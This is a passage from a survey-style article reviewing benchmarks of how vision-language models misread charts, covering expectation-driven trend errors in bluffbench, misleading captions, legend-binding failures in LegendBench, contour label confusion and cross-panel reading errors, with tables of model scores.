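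QCalEval provides little evidence about how models handle signs and reversed axes, however. The automatic part of its description score checks the type of plot and whether each axis is linear or logarithmic, but not which way each axis runs. A model could score well on this part even if it read the reversed axis of an NMR spectrum as increasing from left to right.

One question in Chartography depends on a rule that is in neither the chart nor the prompt. The task is to find the minimum width of a riprap apron at its downstream end. The apron is a layer of loose stone that protects the ground where a drainage pipe empties. The pipe is 48 inches in diameter, and the flow is 73 cubic feet per second. The chart has a curve for each pipe diameter, but the 48-inch curve doesn't cover flows this low.

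An engineer in this situation uses the lowest value on the curve, which is an apron length of 26 feet. The width is the pipe's diameter plus that length:

W = 4 + 26 = 30 feet

Garre and colleagues accept any answer from 29 to 31 feet, and they report that every model missed the rule. Many extended the curve beyond its plotted range. One got a length of about 32 feet this way, then made up a formula that added three times the diameter, which gave 12 + 32 = 44 feet. Either mistake alone would have made the answer wrong, since correcting only the formula gives 36 feet and correcting only the length gives 38. Someone who reads curves perfectly but has never designed an apron could easily extend the curve too.

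## Trends reported as expected instead of as drawn

A model that reads the axes correctly can still get a trend wrong if it ignores the plotted marks. Suppose a scatter plot shows engine power against fuel economy for a set of cars. People who know cars expect fuel economy to fall as power rises, and most text about cars in a model's training data describes the same relationship. Each word of the answer depends on the question and the training as well as the image, so the axis labels alone can make "fuel economy falls" the most probable answer. A caption or a familiar dataset can have the same effect. This may partly explain the stale answers that Jiang and colleagues found after changing a chart's data.

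A model that misreads a reversed axis still uses the plotted marks. Its answer changes when the line changes, but is always the opposite of the correct one. Comparing its answers on rising and falling versions of the same graph distinguishes this error from reporting the expected trend.

| Reader | Answer for a rising line | Answer for a falling line |
|---|---|---|
| Reads correctly | Rises | Falls |
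| Takes the axis upside down | Falls | Rises |
| Expects a fall and ignores the marks | Falls | Falls |

On the rising line alone, the two faulty readers give the same wrong answer. The reader that ignores the marks will do well on most ordinary benchmarks, since most graphs show roughly what people expect, but it fails on graphs with surprising results, which are often the ones most worth reading.

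### Altered datasets in bluffbench

Simon Couch and Sara Altman, who work at the data analysis software company Posit, noticed the problem while developing AI agents that write code, draw plots and comment on them. They built bluffbench to measure it and describe the benchmark in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (2025). In bluffbench, the model writes code to plot a dataset, receives the image and describes what the image shows.

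In 11 of the samples, Couch and Altman had secretly altered a well-known dataset. One is mtcars, a table of car models that comes with the programming language R. They replaced each car's horsepower h with

h′ = h_max − h

where h_max is the highest horsepower in the table. This mirrors the plot from left to right, so the usual negative relation between horsepower and fuel economy becomes positive. It also gives the most powerful car a horsepower of zero, a clue that something is wrong with the data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all reported that fuel economy falls as horsepower increases.

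Another 13 samples use invented data, and only the names of the dataset and its variables suggest a pattern. One gives the weekly study hours and exam scores of 75 students. Scores are about the same however long students study, except for a group at 20 to 25 hours that scores far higher. All three models mentioned this group, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 added that students who study more score slightly better on average, although the data show essentially no correlation.

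Each model had three attempts at every sample, for a total of 33 attempts on the altered datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro got three of these right (9%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got four (12%), according to the later scores in Couch and Altman (2026), *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots*. GPT-5 scored below 10%. On the invented data with suggestive names, the three models scored between 50% and 65%.

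The models scored between 67% and 85% on a third set of plots, whose variables have generic names such as x and y. They therefore failed to describe some patterns even when the names didn't suggest a trend. This probably accounts for part of the shortfall on samples like the study-hours one, but it can't explain scores of around 10%.

### Correct descriptions that the agent rejected

In *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, Altman and Couch (January 2026) looked for the cause by testing Gemini 2.5 Pro and two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one altered dataset, larger diamonds cost less than smaller ones, but none of the three models ever reported this. On plots with generic names, however, GPT-5.2 was right every time, Claude Opus 4.5 92% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Scores were similar or better when the models received only the image and didn't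 write the plotting code. A model that habitually read axes backwards would have failed on the plots with generic names too.

Altman and Couch then tried to make the models rely on the plot. One prompt asked the model to begin with a memo that described only the visual elements, without using any knowledge of the subject, and to ignore the axis labels. After the memo, it could use its prior knowledge. This raised accuracy on the samples with suggestive names to 92%, but neither this prompt nor extra reasoning helped with the altered datasets. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on those datasets stayed at about 10% or lower with every method they tried.

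One attempt split the work between two copies of the same model. The first copy saw the plot but not the conversation, and was told to ignore the labels and describe the visual pattern. The other copy, the main agent, received this description instead of the image. The descriptions were fairly accurate. For the altered diamonds data, the first copy correctly described a negative relation, but the main agent still told the user it was positive.

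Poor vision can't explain that answer, because the main agent only had to repeat a sentence. Altman and Couch conclude that the difficulty is reconciling new evidence with existing beliefs. The conversation identified the data being plotted as the diamonds dataset and didn't mention any changes to it. The main agent may have treated a faulty description as more likely than a faulty dataset. Altman and Couch point out that in ordinary use, a user who has modified the data can say so, which makes a correct reading more likely.

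The Claude models let a developer write the opening of the answer, so Altman and Couch also tried putting the correct description there, as if the model had written it. The model mostly ignored or contradicted it in the rest of the answer. Accuracy rose, but largely because the scoring gave credit for the inserted words.

### Why ignoring background knowledge is not enough

Altman and Couch reject the idea of telling every model to ignore the labels, even though the copy that did so performed well, because data analysis needs background knowledge. An agent that ignored the labels would correctly report a rising pattern in the altered mtcars data, but it wouldn't notice that the pattern is unlikely, since powerful cars rarely use less fuel. A good analyst would report the rise and add that it is suspicious enough to check the data.

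Expectations can also be a reasonable guide when the image is hard to read. Suppose a reader believes that 99% of plots of two variables show a fall, and judges the direction of a plot correctly 95% of the time. If the plot appears to rise, the probability that it really does is

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16

so "it falls" is still the better bet. If the same reader judged directions correctly 99.9% of the time, the probability would be 91%, and the reader should believe the plot. Someone who needs to know about surprising results is badly served by a reader who makes this bet silently. It is more useful to hear both what the plot appears to show and why that is unexpected.

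Image quality has a similar influence on models. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) tested eleven open models on images that contradict what a model would expect, though none were graphs. The clarity of the image and the strength of the expectation separately affected how much a model relied on the image. Blurring made models rely less on the image whether the expectation was weak or strong. But none of their changes to an already clean image made models rely on it more, so sharpening a graph that is already easy to read may not help.

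### Newer models and subtler flaws

Newer models have raised scores on the altered datasets far more than any of the prompts did. The table, from Couch and Altman's June 2026 rerun, lists each model that set a new record on those datasets.

| Model | Release | Correct on altered datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% |
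| Gemma 4 26B | March 2026 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% |

The last two models are only two answers apart in 33 attempts. Claude Fable 5 may also be better than its score suggests, because most of its failures came on samples where Anthropic's safety filter misclassified the request as a biology question and passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Couch and Altman expect that a human data scientist would score close to 100%, but they didn't test any.

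Bluffbench has been public since November 2025, so newer models may have been trained on it or may recognise it as a test. It is also simpler than real work. The model has one tool and usually no background instructions, and it receives the request to plot the data in the first message.

Later experiments at Posit (2026) make memorisation a less likely explanation. The same kind of trick mostly no longer worked in longer, more realistic sessions. The developers also reversed the trick by asking the models to transform the data and then showing them a plot of the untransformed data. The models reliably noted that the plot looked unchanged, even though they had just run code that should have changed it.

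Posit therefore built bluffbench2 around flaws that could occur in real data, such as readings from a stuck sensor or missing values filled in along a straight line. The agent first does unrelated work, then draws a plot that contains the flaw. It gets full credit for mentioning the flaw unprompted and half credit for mentioning it when the user asks what the plot shows. In July 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 16%.

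Posit attributes these failures mainly to vision, because models consistently mentioned the flaws when the developers made them slightly more visible. Expectations may still play a part. The agents sometimes added an unrequested fitted trend line, and they were then much less likely to notice the flaw. With the expected pattern drawn over the data, the flaw could be hidden or seem unimportant.

### The same marks under different labels

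The cleanest way to separate expectation from poor vision is to change only a graph's labels. One could show a model the same rising scatterplot with three sets of labels: neutral ones, such as x and y; congruent ones, such as the weight and price of diamonds, which suggest a rise; and contradictory ones, such as horsepower and fuel economy, which suggest a fall. Any consistent difference between the answers must then come from the labels.

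| Neutral labels | Congruent labels | Contradictory labels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | The model reads the marks |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Expectation overrides a plot the model can read |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The model can't read the plot and relies on expectation |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model misreads the marks or the axis |

Without the neutral copy, the second and third rows would look the same. Bluffbench has plots with neutral names, but they show different data from the altered plots, so some of the difference in scores could come from the plots themselves. However, a simple reversed trend shouldn't be harder to see than an ordinary one.

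*Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the full test, with 48 multiple-choice questions about charts that contradict well-known facts. One bubble chart, for example, shows Mars as larger than Jupiter. Each question has one option that matches the chart and another that matches the real world. The 15 models also answered the questions with neutral placeholders instead of the real names, and again with the real names but no chart.

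| Model | Chart's answer, neutral names | Chart's answer, real names | Real-world answer, real names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 91% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 79% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 64% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75% | 49% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 73% | 38% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72% | 33% | 54% |
| Grok 4.3 | 34% | 17% | 60% |

All 15 models gave the chart's answer less often when the real names were present, by 3 to 39 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick dropped the most, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. Grok 4.3 got only a third of the neutral charts right, so it gives real-world answers partly as a fallback when it can't read the chart.

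These figures probably understate what the models can do. Lee and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting and asked for only the letter of the answer. On a standard chart-reading test, asking GPT-5.5 to explain its steps raised its accuracy from 80% to 94%. The results also combine several kinds of question, without separate figures for trends.

Thirty people answered the questions that used real names. They chose the chart's answer 61% of the time and the real-world answer 13% of the time, and each person favored the chart overall. When their answers differed from the chart's, they matched the real world about a third of the time, compared with three quarters of the time for GPT-5.5.

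Expectations can also affect how people read charts. In *Seeing What You Believe or Believing What You See?*, Xiong, Stokes and colleagues (2022) asked people to estimate the strength of the correlation in scatter plots. Estimates were more accurate when the axes were labeled X and Y than when the same plots had meaningful labels, such as the number of environmental regulations and air quality. Lee and colleagues didn't show people the charts with neutral names, so their test doesn't measure how much expectation affected the human answers.

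Lee and colleagues also tried telling the models to treat the chart as the truth. To measure the effect, they first corrected each score for guessing and then calculated two ratios for every question:

- C, the score for the chart's answer with real names, divided by the score for the same chart with neutral names
- F, the score for the real-world answer with the chart present, divided by the score for that answer without a chart

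The index (C − F)/(C + F), averaged over the questions, ranges from −1 for a model that follows only facts to +1 for one that follows only the chart. Dividing by the neutral score distinguishes a model that reads charts badly from one that ignores them.

The instruction moved 12 of the 15 models significantly towards the chart. Qwen3-VL 32B's index rose from −0.50 to +0.60, but GPT-5.5's didn't improve. On a question comparing the quarterly revenues of IBM and Facebook, GPT-5.5 gave the chart's answer every time with neutral names and 97% of the time with real names, but only 29% of the time when told to trust the chart.

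The opposite instruction, to put facts first, unexpectedly made Qwen3-VL 32B follow the chart more. Its typical answer also grew from 7 tokens to 212 and usually began by describing the chart. Lee and colleagues suggest that the instruction made the model examine the chart more thoroughly, though they can't rule out other explanations.

*See or Recall* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025), an older paper, tested GPT-4o on charts with and without identifying names and found that the names can help or hurt, depending on the data.

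| Data in the charts | With names | Without names |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 57.6% | 55.2% |
| Randomly generated | 44.2% | 62.4% |

Names made little difference overall when the data were real, but lowered scores by 18 points when the data were made up. In one pie chart, Apple had the smallest share of the smartphone market, but GPT-4o picked Lenovo and wrote that this was "according to the pie chart". A reference to the chart in a model's explanation therefore does not prove that the model used it.

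*Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo, 2026) tests all three kinds of label, but on software diagrams instead of graphs. An arrow between two boxes shows, for example, that "Dog" is a kind of "Animal". The contradictory version reverses the arrow, and the neutral one replaces the names with initials. Reversing the arrow lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average for eight open models and by 10 for GPT-5.4 Mini, while GPT-5.4 stayed at about 91%. With three boxes and every arrow reversed, GPT-5.4 got 86% right and GPT-5.4 Mini got 65%.

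None of these studies tests current models on the same trend graph with neutral, congruent and contradictory labels. The evidence that expectation causes models to invert trends comes from combining two sources. The first, bluffbench, tests trends but uses different plots for its neutral condition. The second, by Lee and colleagues, uses matched charts but covers more than trends.

### False captions and blurred labels

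The caption of a scientific figure can suggest an answer even more directly than the axis labels. Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* with SciFigBench, a set of 250 bar, line and pie charts from scientific preprints. With altered images, captions and questions, the benchmark has more than 34,000 test cases across eight models.

In one test, researchers added two or three plausible but false claims to a figure's caption and asked models to describe the figure. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the image over the caption for 89% of the false claims. Llama 4 Maverick did so for 74%, the largest Qwen3-VL model for 54% and Microsoft's small Phi-4 Multimodal for 5%. The claims concerned many features of a figure, so these percentages don't measure how often models invert trends.

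False statements in a question can mislead a model in the same way. For one question, models had to compare two bars after being told that one was about 20 high, when its height was 14. Another question was about a benchmark line that wasn't in the chart. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.91 out of 1 for resisting false values and 0.88 for resisting invented features, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.75 and 0.77. A user who asks why a curve falls when it actually rises makes the same kind of mistake.

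A partly false caption can be better than none. GPT-5.2's descriptions scored 91.3 out of 100 with the altered captions and 89.6 without captions, because the accurate parts of each caption helped the model give a more complete description. Removing captions to protect a model from false claims would also remove this help.

Oamen and colleagues also blurred single elements, such as a label, and asked the model to read them. In one set of figures, the blurred text couldn't be worked out from the rest of the chart, so the correct answer was that it couldn't be determined. The table shows how often four of the models gave that answer, both when asked directly and when describing the whole figure.

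| Model | Admitted it when asked directly | Mentioned it in a description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 15% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 23% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 5% | 2% |

GPT-5.2 invented an answer to 96% of the direct questions. It also admitted uncertainty in 8%, so it sometimes did both. In one chart the blurred label was "Academic Funding", and GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", which appears nowhere in the figure. Yet it described intact figures best of the eight models, slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

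In another set of figures, the context was enough to recover the blurred element, for example from a regular sequence of axis labels. When asked to fill in such an element, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 66% of the time and GPT-5.2 59%. For elements that nobody could recover, the models' guesses were right only 5% to 14% of the time. The models can sound equally confident in both cases, so a user who sees only the answer can't tell whether the model inferred it from the figure or made it up.

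## Legend confusion and values taken from the wrong series or panel

On a graph with several series, a reader has to know which marks a question is about before measuring anything. Answering a question with the help of a legend takes four steps. The reader finds the legend entry, for example that Finance is the dashed blue line, matches it to that line in the plot, reads a value off the line, and reasons with the value, perhaps by comparing Finance with another series.

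The steps after a binding mistake still work normally. On the invented plot, the wrong reading of +10 for series A looks plausible because it lies within the axis range and on a real line. An imprecise reading is usually close to the true value, but a reading from the wrong series can be off by as much as the gap between the two series.

*Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) describes a question that depends on the third-highest line in a chart, which belongs to the United States. The correct reading is 25 terawatt-hours. One version of a model confidently calculated a value from Europe's line instead, and another did the same with China's.

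Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily reveal such a mistake. On the professional charts in Chartography, Garre and colleagues found that models reasoning at greater length often kept a wrong observation, because they worked out what followed from it instead of looking at the chart again. These mistakes can be serious when someone reuses the data. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for converting documents into text and tables, treats swapped column headers as a critical error. If a model swaps the names of two series when converting a chart into a table, the table has this error.

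### Testing each step separately

A model can read a legend correctly but still fail to apply it. *From Charts to Code* (2025), a benchmark in which models write code to redraw charts, includes a case where the model identified the order of the legend's colours but didn't use that order for the plotted objects.

*LegendBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often each step fails, using generated charts whose data, legend and questions can be changed independently. It contains 26,689 instances from 900 base charts, each pairing one version of a chart with one question. It covers seven chart types, including lines, bars, scatter plots and heatmaps. The legends include ordinary boxes, names printed next to the marks, and colour bars that map shades to numbers.

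Many of the questions form chains. For "What is the value of 'Finance' in 2015?", the model must also identify how the legend depicts Finance and which marks in the plot belong to it. It answers each question without access to its other answers. Chain accuracy is the share of chains in which every answer is right.

The table gives the results for seven of the twelve models.

| Model | Reading the legend | Binding | Value extraction | Reasoning | Single questions | Whole chains |
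|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 84.4% | 78.3% | 74.2% | 83.8% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 86.2% | 69.0% | 62.3% | 56.8% | 71.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8% | 75.2% | 47.6% | 53.7% | 67.8% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.6% | 67.9% | 49.4% | 52.4% | 66.1% | 25.6% |
| GLM-4.6V | 78.7% | 62.6% | 51.9% | 53.4% | 64.6% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 76.8% | 61.5% | 57.7% | 50.4% | 64.2% | 21.3% |
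| Qwen3-8B | 75.5% | 52.9% | 43.6% | 47.1% | 58.0% | 14.2% |

All seven models read the legend more accurately than they bind its entries to the marks, but their largest drops in accuracy come at different steps. Qwen3.5-27B drops 17 points between reading and binding. Gemini 2.5 Flash drops only five points between those steps, then 28 between binding and value extraction. Gemini therefore often finds the right marks but misjudges their value, an error that can also happen on a chart with a single series.

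Zhang and colleagues argue from the gap between single questions and whole chains that a correct final answer can hide failures at earlier steps. That may be true, but a chain is harder simply because it needs several correct answers. If GPT-5.6 Sol's errors at each step were independent, its expected accuracy on a chain of reading, binding and value extraction would be

0.911 × 0.844 × 0.783 ≈ 0.60

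and adding a reasoning question would lower this to about 0.45. The actual figure of 52.4% lies between the two, so the gap alone doesn't show that the model reached correct answers by faulty steps. It does show that the most accurate of the twelve models could get every step right in only about half the chains.

The conditional reasoning score helps separate reasoning errors from reading errors by counting a reasoning question only if the model answered all the earlier questions in the chain correctly. With this condition, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rises from 74.2% to 84.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 53.7% to 79.5%. Many apparent reasoning errors therefore seem to start with a misread legend or value. Part of the rise could also occur because the charts on which a model gets the early steps right are probably easier.

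Four older chart-specialist models did far worse than the general ones, and none read more than about 17% of the legends correctly. One of them, ChartLlama, scored perfectly on conditional reasoning, but that score is based on a handful of cases because the model got just 0.1% of its chains right.

Very simple charts may cause current models little trouble, since even the two small models that Niu and colleagues tested handled swapped legends well on plain bar charts. LegendBench has more kinds of charts, marks and legends, any of which could make matching legend entries to marks harder.

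### Reordering and swapping legend entries

A model may also find the right series without using the legend, such as by matching the first name listed to the highest line. LegendBench tests for this with counterfactual variants that change the legend but not the data.

Suppose the legend of the invented plot lists series A above series B. Reordering the legend puts B on top, but each name keeps its symbol, so A still starts at −8. Swapping the names instead puts A beside the flat line's symbol, so the correct starting value for A becomes +10, although neither line has moved. A model that uses the legend will answer −8 after the reordering and +10 after the swap, but one that identifies A in some other way may answer −8 both times.

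Consistency is the share of cases in which a model gives the same correct answer after a change that leaves the names attached to the same marks, such as moving, shrinking or reordering the legend. Responsiveness is the share in which the model switches to the new correct answer after the legend is changed to match names to different marks. If a question identifies a series by its colour, the program rewrites the question to fit the new legend.

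| Model | Consistency | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64.8% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.8% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.2% | 56.4% |
| GLM-4.6V | 59.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 46.0% |

GPT-4.1 mini follows a changed legend only 31% of the time, about half as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash is less than four points ahead on single questions, so the two models would score nearly the same on an ordinary benchmark. GPT-4.1 mini looks reliable as long as the names stay with their marks, with a consistency of 61%, close to its overall accuracy of 64%.

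The responsiveness score doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 mini, when it failed, repeated the answer to the original chart or gave a new wrong one. The score also includes variants that give series similar colours, so some failures could come from trouble telling the colours apart.

Low responsiveness could matter even though few authors publish graphs with swapped legend entries, because an ordinary figure may use unconventional colours. A climate plot might draw the warmest scenario in blue, for example.

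### Colours, textures and the order of entries

Zhang and colleagues then ran three controlled experiments, changing one feature of the chart at a time. The main results are for Qwen3.5-27B. In the first, they changed how the chart distinguishes its series. The column for using the legend covers questions that require matching an entry to the plot or reading a value from it.

| Marks | How the series differ | Reading the legend | Using it in the plot | Reasoning |
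|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, areas and pie slices | Colour | 100% | 80% | 87% |
| Bars, areas and pie slices | Texture | 83% | 50% | 70% |
| Bars, areas and pie slices | Colour and texture | 96% | 72% | 87% |
| Lines | Colour | 84% | 86% | 89% |
| Lines | Marker shape | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Lines | Line style | 83% | 76% | 83% |
| Lines | Colour and marker shape | 100% | 83% | 92% |
| Scatter points | Colour | 80% | 83% | 93% |
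| Scatter points | Marker shape | 88% | 83% | 100% |
| Scatter points | Colour and marker shape | 85% | 92% | 100% |

Texture caused the most trouble. Qwen3.5-27B could usually describe a hatched or dotted entry in the legend, but when it had to use that entry to read the plot, only half its answers were right. A small legend box shows just a piece of the pattern, which may make the pattern hard to recognise on a large bar. Many figures made for black-and-white printing use such patterns.

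Adding a second cue to colour doesn't always help. Marker shapes raised accuracy in using colour legends on scatter plots from 83% to 92%. But adding texture to coloured bars lowered accuracy from 80% to 72%, even though colour alone identified every series.

The second experiment tested whether the model confuses a name's place in the legend with the rank of its series in the chart. Some authors list the legend entries in the same order as the lines, with the highest line first, so a model could find the rank of a series by counting down the legend without looking at the lines.

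Zhang and colleagues rotated the names through the legend so that each appeared once in every position, without changing the rest of the chart or the correct answer. With four series, a name's legend position matches its true rank in only one version, so a model that always reported legend position as rank would be right only in that version.

Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy was 0.58 when the legend order agreed with the ranking in the chart and 0.30 when they conflicted. In the conflicting versions, 36% of its answers matched the legend position and 30% matched the true rank. For 16% of the names, it followed the legend in every rotation. Plotting programs often list series in the order the researcher added them, so many real legends will conflict with the ranking in the chart.

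### Answering without the needed entry

When the legend doesn't contain enough information to answer a question, the right response is that the question can't be answered. The third experiment hid different parts of the legend. A question counted as unanswerable only if the remaining entries weren't enough to answer it.

| What the legend still showed | Unanswerable questions the model declined | Share of refusals that were right |
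|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 94% |
| One entry for another series | 11% | 98% |
| Every entry except the target's | 2% | 5% |
| Only the target's entry | 2% | 33% |

When the legend omitted only the target series, Qwen3.5-27B almost never declined an unanswerable question. Nearly all of its few refusals were on questions counted as answerable. Some of the questions counted as unanswerable may have been answerable by elimination. If a chart has three lines and the legend names two, the missing name must belong to the third.

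In the last row of the table, the target's legend entry was visible, so a question about that series alone remained answerable. The 2% refers only to questions that needed something more, such as a comparison with a series whose entry was hidden. It therefore doesn't show that the model invented a match for the target.

These refusal rates are puzzlingly low, because the same model declined 77% of the unanswerable questions on the main benchmark. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of a partly hidden legend, but that can't be the full explanation, because the model declined only 18% when the whole legend was gone. On the main benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol declined 95% and GPT-4.1 mini 4%, so a model's accuracy on single questions is a poor guide to whether it will decline when an entry is missing.

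### Training on the weakest steps

The step-by-step scores also suggest which skills to train. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on equal amounts of data from their generator. One copy got a random selection, and the other got mostly questions about binding and value extraction, the steps where the original model was weak. They tested both copies on held-out LegendBench questions and on ChartQA.

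| Training | Reading the legend | Binding | Value extraction | Reasoning | Whole chains | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 52.9% | 43.6% | 47.1% | 14.2% | 83.80% |
| Random selection | 80.3% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 55.1% | 21.7% | 82.65% |
| Weakest steps | 83.6% | 69.0% | 50.7% | 52.1% | 24.6% | 84.32% |

Training on the weakest steps raised binding by 16 points, about twice as much as training on a random selection did. It beat the random selection by less than two points on value extraction, and it helped reasoning less. After this training, the model still got about half the values wrong.

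The targeted training had little benefit outside LegendBench. ChartQA accuracy rose by half a point, which could easily be chance, while random training lowered it by just over a point. Zhang and colleagues take the increase as evidence that the underlying skill improved. A safer reading is that the targeted training didn't lower accuracy on ChartQA, where many questions don't test legend binding.

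### Labels printed next to the marks

Placing names and values directly on the plot removes the need to look them up in a separate legend, but it creates another problem if the nearest label belongs to something else. Kawakatsu, Ly and Takasu (2026) tested this in *TerraArt* on contour plots, whose lines join points of equal value, like the height lines on a hiking map.

In their main test, Kawakatsu and colleagues asked the model whether a point A was higher or lower than most of the area around it, so guessing would be right half the time. A lies inside several rings, only two of which have a printed value. If the inner one is at 900 metres and the outer one at 890, A is higher than its surroundings, but a reader who attaches 890 to the inner ring will conclude that A lies in a hollow. The researchers kept each value on its own ring and changed only which of the two values was closer to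 A.

| Model | Inner ring's value closer to A | Outer ring's value closer to A |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 75% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 82% | 21% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73% | 29% |

GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 scored well below chance. They must often have attached the nearest number to the inner ring, which gives the opposite of the correct answer. The plots were clear enough, since two authors answered 107 of 108 questions correctly in a blind check.

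When Kawakatsu and colleagues counted only plots on which an open model had copied out both values correctly, accuracy still fell in seven of the eight models they could compare, so misreading the digits doesn't fully explain the errors. As they moved the competing label away from A, Qwen3.8 27B's accuracy rose gradually from 20% to 62%.

The same error occurred on scatter plots, where all seven open models in that comparison lost accuracy when another group's name was closest to the point in question. A crowded figure with names written among the points could easily cause this. On contour maps with automatically placed labels, Kawakatsu and colleagues found that the nearest label belonged to the wrong line for 78% of random points inside a labelled ring. A reader who always took the nearest label would be wrong that often, but models don't always take it.

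All seven open models tested still made the error after being told that a number gives the value of the line it sits on. Training two small models on 20,000 contour plots removed the error in three of four attempts, but only for contour plots. On scatter plots and maps of real terrain, a significant loss of accuracy remained after every attempt. This is another reason to doubt that practice on one kind of legend or label teaches models to match labels to the right data in general.

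### The wrong group or a wrong reading

Scientific figures often spread an experiment over several panels. One panel may identify a material, and another may show how it responds to heat. A model has to match the material and conditions across panels, often without a shared legend.

*CrossPanel* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,650 multiple-choice questions about such figures, most of them from biology, medicine, materials science and chemistry. In 2,155 of the questions, the result of one reading determines where to take the next. One question asks the model to choose a treatment group by its sensory scores at six months and then read that group's motor scores at twelve months. A model that chooses the wrong group in the first panel will then read the wrong group's scores in the second. All 15 models did worse on these questions than on the 495 that combine separate readings.

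For 251 questions, Lu and colleagues also checked the facts in each model's explanation. They recorded whether the model had chosen the right object and conditions, whether it had followed that object to the right place in another panel, and whether it had read what was there correctly. They judged the last two for the object the model had actually chosen, so a correct reading of the wrong group counts as an error in choosing the object, not in reading.

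Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made both kinds of mistake. On a question about the shape of mouse cells, it chose the human group, then correctly found the longest bar in that group's plot. On another question, it correctly chose the material with the lowest glass-transition temperature, but reported that the sharp peaks in that material's X-ray pattern disappeared at 150–200 °C instead of 200–230 °C.

| Model | Right object | Right reading for the chosen object | Right answer | Right answer and all facts right |
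|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 85.3% | 80.5% | 75.7% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 84.5% | 71.7% | 71.3% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 80.9% | 70.9% | 72.1% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 86.1% | 68.1% | 68.9% | 57.0% |
| Molmo2-8B | 59.4% | 26.7% | 45.0% | 14.3% |

Reading errors were the most common kind for every model, even after Lu and colleagues stopped counting a correct reading of the wrong group as one. This fits Chartography's finding that models often choose the right curve but misjudge its value. However, even the two strongest models in the table failed to identify the right object in about one response in seven.

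The share of correct answers that came with at least one clear factual error ranged from 8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 57% for Molmo2-8B. Multiple choice makes it easier to answer correctly despite such errors, because a model can pick the right option by luck or from the wording. On a similar set of questions, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered 35% correctly without seeing the figure, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

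The audit has limits. GPT-6 Astra judged the explanations, and an explanation may not reflect how a model reached its answer. None of the 15 models was among the strongest available in November 2026.

Lu and colleagues then used 57 questions to test which errors each of two kinds of help corrects. The first was a hint that named the right object and conditions without giving the measurement. The second supplied enlarged, overlapping quarters of the figure alongside the full version, so that the model could see more detail.

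Qwen3.5-35B-A3B correctly read the right object in 29 cases without help, 42 with the hint, 30 with the extra images and 39 with both. The hint's gain of 13 cases has a wide margin of error, from about 6 to 21, but is clearly larger than the gain from the extra images. The model's main difficulty on these questions was finding the right place in the figure. When told where to look, it could usually read the value from the original figure.

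The smaller Qwen3.5-4B needed both the hint and the extra images. With the hint alone, its correct readings rose from 25 to 32, but its correct answers stayed at 32. With both, it made 36 correct readings and gave 39 correct answers. GLM-4.6V-Flash also made the most correct readings with both.

The hints came from people who had already worked out which object and conditions mattered, which is a large part of solving a question with several steps. Users can give similar help by naming the relevant group and panel in the question, but not when they need the model to find the group.

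In the question about sensory and motor scores, Qwen3.5-4B correctly chose the blue group when given only the hint, but misread the group's median motor score as about zero. With only the extra images, it still chose the wrong group. With both the hint and the images, it chose the blue group and correctly read the median as about 0.5.

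## Where in the model the error arises

When a model reports 4 for a bar that reaches 4.99, the wrong answer alone doesn't show which part of the model failed. There are three main candidates:

- *Encoder loss.* The vision encoder doesn't record the mark's position precisely enough. A survey, *Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding* (2026), takes this view and blames lost spatial detail when a model assigns a bar or point to the wrong tick.
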